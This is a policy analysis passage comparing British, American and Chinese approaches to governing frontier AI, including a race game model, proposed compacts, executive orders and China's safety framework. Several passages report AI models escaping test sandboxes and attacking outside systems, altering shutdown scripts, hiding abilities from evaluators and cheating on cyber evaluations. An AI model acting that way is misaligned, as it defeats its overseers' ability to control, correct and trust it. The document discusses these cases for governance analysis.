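| Careful | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Rush | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

In the assurance game, a country's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. If the rival is careful with probability *p*, caution has an expected value of 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p*, and rushing has an expected value of 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*. Caution is better when *p* is above one half. At 60% its expected value is 2.8, against 2.6 for rushing, and at 40% it is 2.2 against 2.4. If each country thinks the other is more likely to rush than to be careful, both will rush and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 4 they would each get if both were careful.

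A credible pledge can therefore be enough, because a country that believes its rival's pledge has no reason to cheat. But a country that plans to rush also gains when its rival is careful, since it gets 3 instead of 2. It would make the same promise, so the promise alone doesn't show which kind of country is making it. A country can make its pledge more credible by doing something that a rusher would avoid, such as letting foreign evaluators examine its models.

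In the prisoner's dilemma, rushing is worth 2 + 2*p* and caution 1 + 2*p*. Rushing is worth one point more whatever the rival does, so trust makes no difference to the choice. The two countries need a penalty of more than one point for rushing, or more than four points if a rusher has only a one-in-four chance of getting caught. Penalties also help in the assurance game, where a half-point penalty that is sure to be applied lowers the trust that caution requires from one half to one quarter.

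The United States and China may be racing because each would rather win alone than be safe together, which would make the race a prisoner's dilemma. Or each may prefer shared safety but not trust the other to hold back. Observers can't tell which from the race alone, because the two countries would race in either case. Andrew Puzder, the American ambassador to the EU, seemed to describe the prisoner's dilemma when he said in September that Washington would not let anyone regulate American companies so heavily that they could not outpace China. But officials may also talk that way as a bargaining position.

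These payoffs are invented, and small changes to them can change the result. If being careful while the rival rushes is worth 0 instead of 1, being careful in the assurance game makes sense only if the rival is at least two-thirds likely to be careful too. A government that expects the loser of the race to become militarily weak would set that payoff very low. States also choose more than once. A country that rushes today may gain one point but lose one in every later round because its rival stops being careful, and this can deter it without a formal penalty. This deterrent fails if the rival cannot see the rushing, or if the winner's lead is so large that no later round matters.

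Most states have no frontier developer, so they are not players in the game, and their signatures do not make either player more careful. They can affect the game only by changing the players' payoffs, as Macron's rule on market access would.

### The Manchester Compact

Britain wants to turn this argument into an agreement among the parties involved. In September, before his first meeting with Trump as prime minister, Burnham presented Britain as an "honest broker" with good relations with the EU, the United States and China (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). On 30 November he set out four guardrails for the Manchester Compact. The table follows the wording of 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, and its last column lists questions the British government has not answered.

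| Guardrail | What Britain proposes | What remains undefined |
|---|---|---|
| Control | AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in | Who must be able to step in, and whether developers may publish weights that they cannot recall |
| Openness | Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly | What counts as an incident, who receives the report, and the deadline |
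| Independent checks | Outside experts can check that developers are managing the risks | Who chooses the experts, what access they get, and what follows a bad result |
| Public benefit | AI serves science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors | How anyone would measure success, and who decides which actors are bad |

A government can be much more precise in domestic law than in an international agreement. A British cyber security bill, for example, would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours and would fine those that fail to meet its requirements.

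The AI Security Institute is to publish draft standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami this month, where Burnham will outline his ideas. Inc. Russia describes the drafts as voluntary standards on monitoring frontier models, openness about automated research, and managing risk. Britain then leads the G20 through 2027 and hopes to secure agreement at the Manchester summit on 27–28 November 2027. Burnham has acknowledged that the world cannot wait that long. In their letter, the institute's directors say they think automated research could speed up progress substantially during 2027, before any leader signs an agreement.

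Some of the work can start sooner. Britain has offered the institute's expertise to other countries, and in October it agreed with Canada to develop security standards that both countries could recognise (The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership*). Britain's last Budget added £500 million for testing frontier models, AI-powered cyber defence and protecting public services.

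It is less clear which countries the Compact is meant to include. Burnham speaks of a G20 accord, and because the G20 normally decides by consensus, the United States and China could each block it. But according to The National, the British government also wants a regulatory "coalition of the willing". A coalition could move faster and ask more of its members, but it could also leave out the two countries whose race it is meant to slow.

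Britain has not said whether companies would sign the Compact or whether it would be binding. So far Burnham has only asked developers to be transparent. Stuart Harvey, who runs the data company Datactic, argues in ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* that laboratories are unlikely to open up voluntarily and that Britain should consider making transparency a condition of operating there. Such a condition would add a penalty to the game, which Burnham's proposed pledge does not.

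### Uncertain forecasts and unsettled tests

Critics object that governments are preparing for a catastrophe that may never come. The institute's directors call themselves highly uncertain, and the House of Lords Library finds that uncertainty about the likelihood, nature and timing of a loss of control makes policy difficult. Darren Jones, a former British minister who wants a treaty and "a safety first approach", acknowledged in AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* that some people see the warnings as marketing before companies sell their shares.

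Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, gives a more careful version. It discusses a November study in which the evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic is improving its models at about twice its earlier rate on well-specified tasks. Sceptics replied that Anthropic had removed too much data from the public version for anyone to check the estimate, and that its spending on computing power was growing even faster. The essay warns that fear of self-improving AI could lead governments to treat any use of AI to improve AI as suspect and to ignore the harm to growth and national security. But it also calls handing control of development to AI a bad idea and supports worldwide laws and norms against it. That is close to Burnham's first guardrail, so the two disagree mostly about how much else to regulate.

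Supporters reply that some precautions are worth taking even if the forecasts are wrong. The July letter asked governments to develop the tools for slowing AI research, not to slow it yet. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose tests for such measures. Each should target only work that could cause serious and irreversible harm, leave the spread of existing AI alone, do little harm if the danger never appears, avoid punishing cautious laboratories and countries, and avoid creating a regulator that somebody could misuse.

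Incident reporting would probably count as a low-regret measure. If the fears are wrong, it will have wasted some staff time, and if they are right, governments will need a working channel that they cannot build in a week. Requiring developers to prove that a model is safe before release would not count, because it delays useful products whether or not the danger is real. The reply therefore justifies minimum safeguards, but not the strictest reading of "safety first". Fist and colleagues also recommend extending the American lead over China to gain time and bargaining power, but Beijing is unlikely to see that as low-regret.

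The other objection is that early rules could lock in the wrong tests, because testing methods are changing quickly. The AI Security Institute reported this year that its measurements of what agents can do changed when it let them use more computing power, and in July it found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If a treaty had copied the institute's 2025 methods, its tests would already be giving misleading results, and amending the treaty would take every signatory's consent.

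Supporters can answer that an agreement could oblige developers to admit independent evaluators and report failures, and leave the test methods to a separate technical document that experts revise. Britain's plan to publish draft standards for discussion fits this approach. Waiting leaves developers to decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, and outsiders often cannot check whether they stay within the limits they set. Some developers want common methods too. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* records complaints from OpenAI and Anthropic that the British and American institutes tested their models differently.

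However, leaving the methods open lets a government that dislikes the agreement sign it and then argue for weaker tests at every revision. A shared method can also spread a mistake. If the British, Canadian and Japanese institutes use the same flawed test, a country without an institute will see three reassuring results and have no way of knowing that all three have the same flaw.

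## The American case against new oversight bodies

If experts do not yet know which tests work, a government can also conclude that it is too early to create a body to enforce them. The Trump administration takes this view and opposes new AI regulators at home and abroad.

Vance told the Paris summit in February 2025 that restricting AI at this stage would paralyse a promising technology and unfairly favour the companies that already dominate it. That September Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI. Washington took part in the UN's Global Dialogue in July 2026 only at working level, as Tanner, Kerry and colleagues note in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

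This general position became a specific request on 1 September 2026, when a White House official said that the United States would press G20 members not to establish new AI oversight bodies. Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*, points out that Washington was asking other countries not to create bodies that could write rules, rather than offering the rules it prefers.

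### The reasons behind the request

Rules that come too early harm the patients and small firms who would have gained from a delayed product, but this harm is easy to overlook because they never learn what they missed. Kratsios's answer is to rely on the regulators that countries already have. According to The Indian Express' *US urges G20 to adopt lighter AI regulation*, he told the G20 ministers that policymakers "should not treat every emerging technology as a first-of-its-kind policy problem". A medical regulator, for instance, already knows how to judge a device that reads scans, whereas a new AI agency would have to learn medicine first. The EU's experience partly supports the warning about haste. It wrote detailed duties for high-risk uses of AI and then, as Tanner and colleagues report, postponed them by 16 months.

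Critics in TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* answer that existing agencies are poorly equipped to regulate autonomous systems. The summer's break-ins are the clearest example. A medical regulator can judge how well a model reads scans, but no sector regulator is responsible for a model that leaves its test environment and attacks another company before it goes on sale.

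Vance's point about incumbents depends on the fixed costs of regulation. A licence that cost $10 million would hardly matter to Google but could use up a start-up's budget. Lawmakers can reduce the problem by licensing only the few companies that train frontier models, which are already rich. The incumbents also disagree among themselves. In Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia urges governments to regulate "practical and actual harm" rather than hypothetical harm. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for safety tests at the same meeting. The Indian Express notes that the American goals mostly match those of the biggest AI companies, which weakens the claim that light regulation protects their smaller rivals.

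Those companies are nearly all American, which helps explain why Washington distrusts global bodies. The UN's scientific panel, whose figures Tanner and colleagues cite, estimates that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. A global regulator would therefore mostly oversee American companies, while nearly all its members would be countries with no such company to lose. China would have a say in how fast the United States could develop AI, and might hide its own work from inspectors.

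Inspectors would also collect secrets worth stealing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that even American federal systems could become targets once they hold sensitive details about models. This is a better reason to design an institution carefully than to have none, since the September Call mentions no inspectors and the United States could refuse to join a body that had them. Staying away can also let others shape the norms, as the Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance* predicted after the American delegation skipped the G20's Johannesburg summit in November 2025.

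The American lead over China can serve as a safeguard. A country that is a year ahead can take 30 days to check a new model and lose only a twelfth of its lead, while a country level with its rival would fall behind. In CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, Trump puts the American lead at "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", but he said in the same remarks that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". A lead gives a country time to be careful, but it improves safety only if the country uses some of that time. It also doesn't protect against accidents in the United States, where the developers behind the summer's break-ins are based.

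### What the G20 agreed

The G20 ministers finished their meeting in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 2 September with two texts, a general statement and the Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick calls this "a historic moment of unity". China and Russia supported the principles along with everyone else.

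Neither of the ministers' texts contains a commitment to avoid creating new AI regulators, although several news outlets reported one. Business Standard and InfoCom's *Συναίνεση του G20 σε αμερικανικό πλαίσιο για πιο ευέλικτους κανόνες ΤΝ* (2026) both list it among the principles. In the G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), the ministers aim to apply existing sector rules "where appropriate", to write new rules only for gaps, and to consider the cost of delay when they assess a regulation. They call on members to develop their own policies and preserve national sovereignty, "while allowing for engagement in international discussions". The principles do not contain the words "artificial intelligence" or "safety".

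In their longer general statement, the G20 ministers (2026) do discuss AI and affirm that consumers will choose the models that suit them "through free market competition". They also acknowledge the G20's 2019 AI principles, which do cover safety.

Washington therefore won broad agreement that governments should prefer existing rules, but no promise about institutions. The ministers also made an exception to that preference, allowing new regulation for "novel considerations that existing legal frameworks cannot adequately address", and a government could easily argue that an AI agent breaking out of its test environment qualifies. Australia, Canada, Germany, Türkiye and the EU, all G20 members, signed the September Call only 19 days later. Virkkunen had signalled the EU's reservations in Chapel Hill, where, according to InfoCom, she cited the recent attacks by uncontrolled models and insisted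 on close international coordination.

The G20's leaders are due to formally adopt the Carolina Principles in Miami this month. If they leave the wording unchanged, it will not obstruct the Manchester Compact.

### Early access instead of a licence

At home, the administration relies on a process that Trump created on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Federal agencies first develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and protects government secrets, then uses these tests to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can ask the government whether a model will be covered while they are still building it.

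If the answer is yes, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to "other trusted partners". The government and the developer choose these partners together. The order does not define them, but the Congressional Research Service gives companies that run critical infrastructure as an example. An electricity company that gets a powerful hacking model early can use it to find and repair weaknesses in its own systems before criminals have anything similar. Under section 3(c), none of this authorises a mandatory licence, clearance or permit.

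The order would do little to constrain the company described at the start of this reference, whose model twice got around the limits of its test environment. It would cover the model only if the model were good enough at hacking. Even then, the company could decline to hand the model over. If it did hand it over, it could still release it 30 days later whatever officials found, because the order attaches no consequence to a bad result. Tanner and colleagues observe that the order does not mention testing the model during those 30 days.

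The order's focus on hacking leaves out other dangers. A model that was excellent at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking would fall below the threshold, and testing what a model can do does not show whether it obeys. The Congressional Research Service adds that developers may refuse to take part, the window may be too short, and the order provides no new money. An earlier draft had asked for up to 90 days, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*, but companies objected that this would slow their releases.

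The scheme still has advantages over a licensing law. The order gave agencies 60 days to set it up, whereas Congress might take years to pass a statute and courts more years to settle its meaning. Officials can revise their benchmarks as models improve. Companies also have reasons to cooperate, since they want government customers and a good relationship with the agencies that could make trouble for them. TechTarget (2026) questions whether access will be truly voluntary for a company that is bidding for federal contracts. That is a fair worry for the company, but the pressure to cooperate also makes the scheme more effective than its wording suggests.

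The government already had separate access to the same models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation has had testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI since 2024, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute, and in May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The first two agreements give it access to major new models before and after release, but do not require anyone to publish the test results. Tanner and colleagues find it unclear whether the centre's work will feed into the new scheme or run alongside it, so the officials with the most experience of testing models may not see them during the 30 days.

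### A coalition for supply chains

The Trump administration resists global bodies but is building groups of its own. In July 2025 Trump made it American policy to have American AI technologies, standards and "governance models" adopted around the world (White House, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Tech*, 2025). The administration wants other countries to share its norms, but it expects those norms to spread along with American products.

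Its main vehicle is Pax Silica, a partnership to secure supplies of computer chips, critical minerals and other AI inputs. It began in December 2025 with Japan, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Israel, according to VOA (2026). Ten more partners joined at a summit in Washington on 25–26 June 2026, bringing the total to 24. The State Department is offering grants of between $1 million and $50 million for a system that would speed trusted shipments through customs, starting with a trial in Panama. At the same summit, the United States and 34 other nations signed the Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership, which supports a pro-growth approach to AI.

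All ten signatories of November's San Francisco Declaration belong to Pax Silica. They promised, among other things, to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology. The table compares these ten, and the ten that joined Pax Silica in June, with the signatories of the two autumn safety texts.

| Safety text signed | Signed the San Francisco Declaration | Joined Pax Silica in June 2026 |
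|---|---|---|
| September Call only | Australia, Singapore, United Arab Emirates | EU, Germany, Kazakhstan |
| Paris Declaration only | Japan, United Kingdom | None |
| Both | None | Netherlands |
| Neither | India, Israel, Qatar, South Korea, United States | Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Greece, Panama |

Nine of the 19 partners in the table have signed at least one of the safety texts. They evidently see no contradiction, and the two commitments hardly conflict, since a government can guard its chip factories and also ask developers to test their models. Membership of the American coalition is therefore poor evidence that a country rejects the safety principle. It may still affect how hard a country will push for the principle. A government that depends on American chips would have to think carefully before turning away an American company for refusing an outside evaluation.

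### When Washington cut off access

In June the administration also showed its partners how quickly it could withdraw American AI. Business Standard reports that the administration briefly imposed export controls that blocked foreign access to Anthropic's models. InfoCom says the controls covered two models and cites security as the reason. The Congressional Research Service says the government required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities.

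Cameron Kerry of the Brookings Institution, one of Tanner's co-authors, argued on 1 July that the embargo had badly damaged the administration's hopes of exporting American AI. A health ministry that builds a diagnosis service on an American model now has to plan for Washington switching off its access. It might pay for a second supplier, or choose an open-weight model that nobody can recall, and Chinese companies make some of the best of those. The suspension therefore worked against one of the administration's own aims. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, told Reuters that competition from these open-weight models had made the administration keener to keep other countries "within the American tech ecosystem".

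The visible effects on trust are mixed. Guterres asked in early July for guaranteed access for developing countries, and Britain's AI Security Institute found in September that its early access to new American models could depend on the White House. But nine governments signed the San Francisco Declaration five months after the suspension. They may trust Washington less than they did but have no better alternative.

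The episode also weakens the claim that the United States manages without licensing. A government that can cut a model off from its foreign customers has much of the power of a licensing authority, and companies can at least read a licence's conditions in advance. Developers may hesitate to show officials a model voluntarily if doing so could lead to a ban. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress examine how the suspension affects companies' willingness to comply.

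### Signs of movement

Since then the administration has accepted some of what safety advocates want, provided that companies do the work themselves. On 29 September Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers. Companies that train frontier models should monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, have an internal team check that monitoring, bring in an independent outside auditor, and have a committee of independent directors make sure that problems get fixed.

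The third layer is the largest concession. Administration officials had distrusted outside evaluators because many have ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters often favour slowing AI down. Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks had dismissed the evaluators' work as "pseudoscience". Eastland's *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* links the change to the November elections, since more than seven in ten voters told pollsters they preferred candidates who wanted stricter guardrails. Google and Meta signed the accord but not the Paris Declaration six weeks later, so the White House can bring in companies that Macron could not.

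Trump called the accord "morally binding", but NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) notes that it has no penalties and no rule on who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, called Trump unserious about the risks. Amodei, who signed, said that how to address them was "still under discussion". Yet the signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations", as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Trump talked of appointing about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise", which would come close to creating a new oversight body, though one that answered to the president.

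The accord takes its name from an order that Trump signed the same day. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'* reprints the order, which requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". For now the new term keeps the old legal definition, so it covers everything from spam filters to frontier models. Most researchers use "superintelligence" only for systems that far exceed human abilities. Negotiators will have to check which meaning a text uses, because an American safety promise about "SI" could cover all AI, while a foreign one about superintelligence could apply to nothing that exists yet.

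Two remarks Trump made about AI in November seem to conflict. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, he acknowledged that AI had some bad elements but said that the United States would not allow any "globalist" regulation of it, according to Interfax-Ukraine. Afterwards he told NBC that he and Xi both thought at least minimal guardrails would be a good thing. Asked what these would consist of, he said that the two leaders had not gone into definitions, Realitatea's *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi* reports. The remarks are compatible if Washington and Beijing would each apply the guardrails at home, since that would need no new international body.

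## China's case for development and security together

Chinese officials also expect each country to write its own AI rules, but unlike the Trump administration they say they want a global framework as well. Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) reports that on 15 September 2026 the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China put equal emphasis on development and security and supported the UN as the main channel for governing AI. He also said that no country or company could find effective solutions alone. In November, his colleague Mao Ning was asked about the San Francisco Declaration. She said that China opposed dividing countries along ideological lines or forming closed, exclusive groupings, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

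People who put safety first see an unexplained danger as a reason to wait. Chinese officials also consider the harm that waiting can do, and they treat a country's exclusion from AI as a harm in itself. Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, argues in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that there is no fixed balance point between safety and innovation, and that safeguards should become stricter as developers find higher risks. Under this approach, the imagined company whose model twice got around its test limits would probably face tighter controls on the model rather than a ban on selling it until someone found the cause.

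*AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from the national standards committee TC260, repeats that development and security have equal weight, but it also calls innovation and development the "first priority" and promises to hold a safety "bottom line". Together these phrases rank development first, as the goal, and make safety a limit on how far anyone may go in pursuing it. Such a rule could be as strict as putting safety first if the limit allowed very little risk, or could restrict almost nobody if it allowed a lot. The committee's principles name harms that call for prompt action, including threats to national security and human survival, but they do not set the level of risk at which a project must stop.

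### The answer to calls for a slowdown

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked AI companies to slow the pace at which they improve their models, and Elon Musk and Sam Altman agreed. Guo replied two days later that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" served no one's interest, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). The next day he was milder, saying that governments should "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control". He neither endorsed nor explicitly rejected a slowdown. Trump also disliked the alarm, but while Beijing promised more safeguards, he said that the only guardrail AI needed was a "strong and smart president", Rediff reports.

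Chinese officials also warn about AI. On 13 September the state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could pose serious risks to China's critical information infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Beijing therefore seems to object less to fear of AI than to how Americans use that fear. Some of the American executives who wanted a slowdown had also warned that a Chinese lead would endanger the United States. Wen called that argument one-sided in the Chinese text of his interview, in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). China also has a strategic reason to be cautious about a slowdown, because one that applied to both countries while American companies were ahead could keep China behind for as long as it lasted.

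### From the 2023 initiative to Framework 3.0

Xi Jinping launched the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. In it, the Chinese government asserts that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever their size or political system, and opposes technological monopolies and coercive measures that disrupt the supply chain. It also calls for AI to remain under human control and for tests that match the level of risk. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, by SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, identifies two of the initiative's principles as the groundwork for what came later: respect for national sovereignty when countries deploy AI, and the idea of AI as a global public good, developed under the UN.

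Xinhua's *Action Plan on Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), released at that year's World AI Conference in Shanghai, contains 13 tasks. The first few concern innovation, industry and digital infrastructure. Safety governance is tenth, with proposals for risk assessment, sharing information about threats, and research on making systems easier to explain. The tasks may not be ranked by importance, but their order is consistent with the "first priority" in the later framework.

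TC260, the standards committee, wrote the first version of its framework in 2024 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Even that version did not rule out that a future AI might obtain resources by itself, copy itself and compete with humans for control. The 2025 version added a principle on preventing loss of control. Version 3.0, published on 14 September 2026, focuses much more on agents.

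The committee sorts risks into three groups: faults in the technology, misuse and accidents when people apply it, and wider effects on society. The first group includes invented answers, biased training data, stolen model weights and models that exceed their permissions. For the last of these, the committee cites reports of models that altered a shutdown script to keep working, hid their abilities from evaluators, and broke out of a test environment into real outside systems. The breakout matches the summer's break-ins, although the committee names no company. The committee warns in the preface that AI shows signs of improving itself recursively and might exceed people's ability to predict and control it. Britain's AI Security Institute gave Burnham much the same warning two months later.

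Other entries would be harder for Washington to accept. The committee lists export controls by "individual countries" as a supply-chain risk inherent in the technology itself. The South Korean news site OhmyNews points to other items missing from American documents, such as content that threatens the state's ideological security, and "cognitive warfare". An appendix on trustworthy AI includes respect for national sovereignty and a right not to be forced to take sides. A foreign government could accept nearly everything in the framework about runaway agents, but accepting the whole text would also mean agreeing that American chip controls endanger AI safety.

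Under the recommendations on agents, each agent should have its own identity and only the permissions it needs, a person should approve high-risk operations, and the operator should withdraw the agent's credentials when it is no longer in use. Regulators should grade systems by where people use them, how capable they are and how widely they have spread, and should set up sandboxes, meaning supervised trials in which a company can make mistakes without the usual penalties. In CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies describes a testing system that combines company self-assessment, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators.

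None of this is legally binding, but Wen calls the framework a benchmark that regulators may use when they judge a company, so a developer that ignores it takes some risk. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the internet regulator's data and technology centre, told CCTV News that China still lacked regular professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of models' guardrails.

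### What the law requires in China

China's binding rules are narrower than the framework but have more force than anything at the federal level in the United States. The Interim Measures for generative AI services, which took effect in August 2023, also include the principle of equal emphasis on development and security. Any company that offers the Chinese public a generative service able to influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the regulator. In practice this works much like a licence, because a major chatbot cannot open to the public until the regulator has accepted its filing. By the end of 2024 the regulator had registered 302 services.

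| Document | Status | What it asks of developers |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures for generative AI services (2023) | Binding | Security assessment and registration for public services that can influence opinion |
| Basic safety requirements for generative AI services (in effect since November 2025) | Recommended national standard | Checks on training data and on a model's answers |
| Guidelines on AI agents (May 2026) | Government policy | Ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour; users keep the final decision |
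| Framework 3.0 (September 2026) | Voluntary | Risk grading, agent identities, human approval of high-risk operations |
| Safety standard for AI agents | Mandatory once finished; drafting had begun by September 2026 | Not yet settled |

The second row, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), shows what the assessments look for. It grew out of a 2024 TC260 technical document that told providers to draw at least 1,000 questions from a test bank and get acceptable answers to at least 90% of them. The document sorted unacceptable answers into five groups, the first of which was content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state. The others included discrimination and violations of people's legal rights. A model could therefore pass by giving safe answers, even if it behaved dangerously as an agent.

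The Interim Measures also exempt research and development that a company does not offer to the Chinese public. If an unreleased model hacked its way out of a Chinese laboratory's tests, as American models did in the summer, the hacking would still be a crime, but the laboratory would not have needed an assessment beforehand. Chinese officials talk about keeping AI under human control at every stage, but the strongest Chinese law applies mainly once a service reaches the public.

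### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Eight more signed two weeks later.

| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30–31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
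| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo (Brazzaville), Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Europe | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |

La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro* reports that by 9 November Guo was counting 38 founding members. Three of the signatories in the table, Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa, also signed the September Call, and Kazakhstan joined the American-led Pax Silica too. For these governments, WAICO is evidently one membership among several.

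The organisation mainly offers help with development. It is to train officials and engineers, support joint research and open-source projects, and match members that need AI tools with members that supply them. Its members will also try to align their rules and technical standards. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, writes that the agreement covers only civilian AI and includes promoting safe and trustworthy AI among its purposes. But none of the functions Magliveras describes involves testing models or checking developers.

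This is one reason observers see little commitment in it. Participants in a July discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise called WAICO more of an optics exercise, with few high-level signatories and no Western ones. They also said, wrongly, that few African countries had taken part; ten of the 29 were African. But The Business Times' *Waico* notes that no member of the G7 or the EU had joined.

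The rules for starting up are also loose, since the agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. China ratified it on 6 November, and Russia's government had accepted it by 18 November, so WAICO may need only one more member to begin work. Magliveras warns that a body of three would hardly be an international organisation, because two members would make a quorum. If all 38 founding members ratify, 26 would make a quorum, and 18 of those could carry a decision if members can't reach consensus. Members will pay on a scale based on the Universal Postal Union's, and WAICO may also accept money from companies and individuals with its council's approval.

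WAICO could still matter without imposing any duties. SESEC points out that most members have limited technical capabilities and asks whether they will end up adopting Chinese-led standards by default. A health ministry that trains its staff on Chinese models, for example, is likely to borrow Chinese methods for judging them. China is also seeking more members. It invited the European Commission to join, the Brussels news site Rapporteur reported in October, and in November its ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, publicly invited the United States, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*. The Shanghai Cooperation Organization, which includes Russia, India and Pakistan, has also promised to uphold the formula of balance in international AI regulation, according to Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*.

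### State control, open weights and motives

Many foreign critics suspect that Chinese "AI security" is mostly about protecting the Communist Party from speech. The assessment rules support this suspicion, since they list political content first among the things to test for. However, Chinese concern about runaway systems also seems sincere. It has appeared in every version of the framework since 2024, beginning before the recent American alarm, and Carnegie Endowment (2025) treats the second version as a comprehensive account of how technical experts and policy advisers in China understand AI risks. Other governments can adopt the rule that a person must approve an agent's riskiest operations without adopting the rules on content.

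The criticism of open weights is harder to answer. Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models, which is hard to reconcile with a promise to keep AI under human control. The Straits Times reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 got past a British AI Security Institute testing sandbox in August, so Chinese models can escape their limits too. TC260 concedes that users may remove an open model's safeguards and that its maker cannot repair every copy.

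Defenders of open models reply that outsiders cannot easily audit the safeguards on closed ones. They can also point out that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI, to analyse the summer's break-in by OpenAI's agents after more restricted American models proved less useful. This is good evidence that open models help people defend against cyberattacks, but it does not show that the help outweighs the danger from models strong enough to attack on their own. Commercial pressure may be pushing Chinese companies towards staged releases and a mixture of open and closed models anyway, according to participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise.

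Distrust of Beijing's motives centres on its insistence on sovereignty and the UN. A government that insists on both can publicly support global rules while knowing that UN members will rarely agree on an inspector and that it could refuse one at home. China could best answer this distrust by letting outsiders check its AI developers. The Straits Times reports that Chinese standards allow developers to commission third-party assessments and envisage outside researchers testing open models, though China has not proposed placing independent monitors inside companies. Foreign institutes can already download and test open-weight models without permission, but they cannot see what happens in a Chinese laboratory before a release.

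### Chinese experts who want stricter controls

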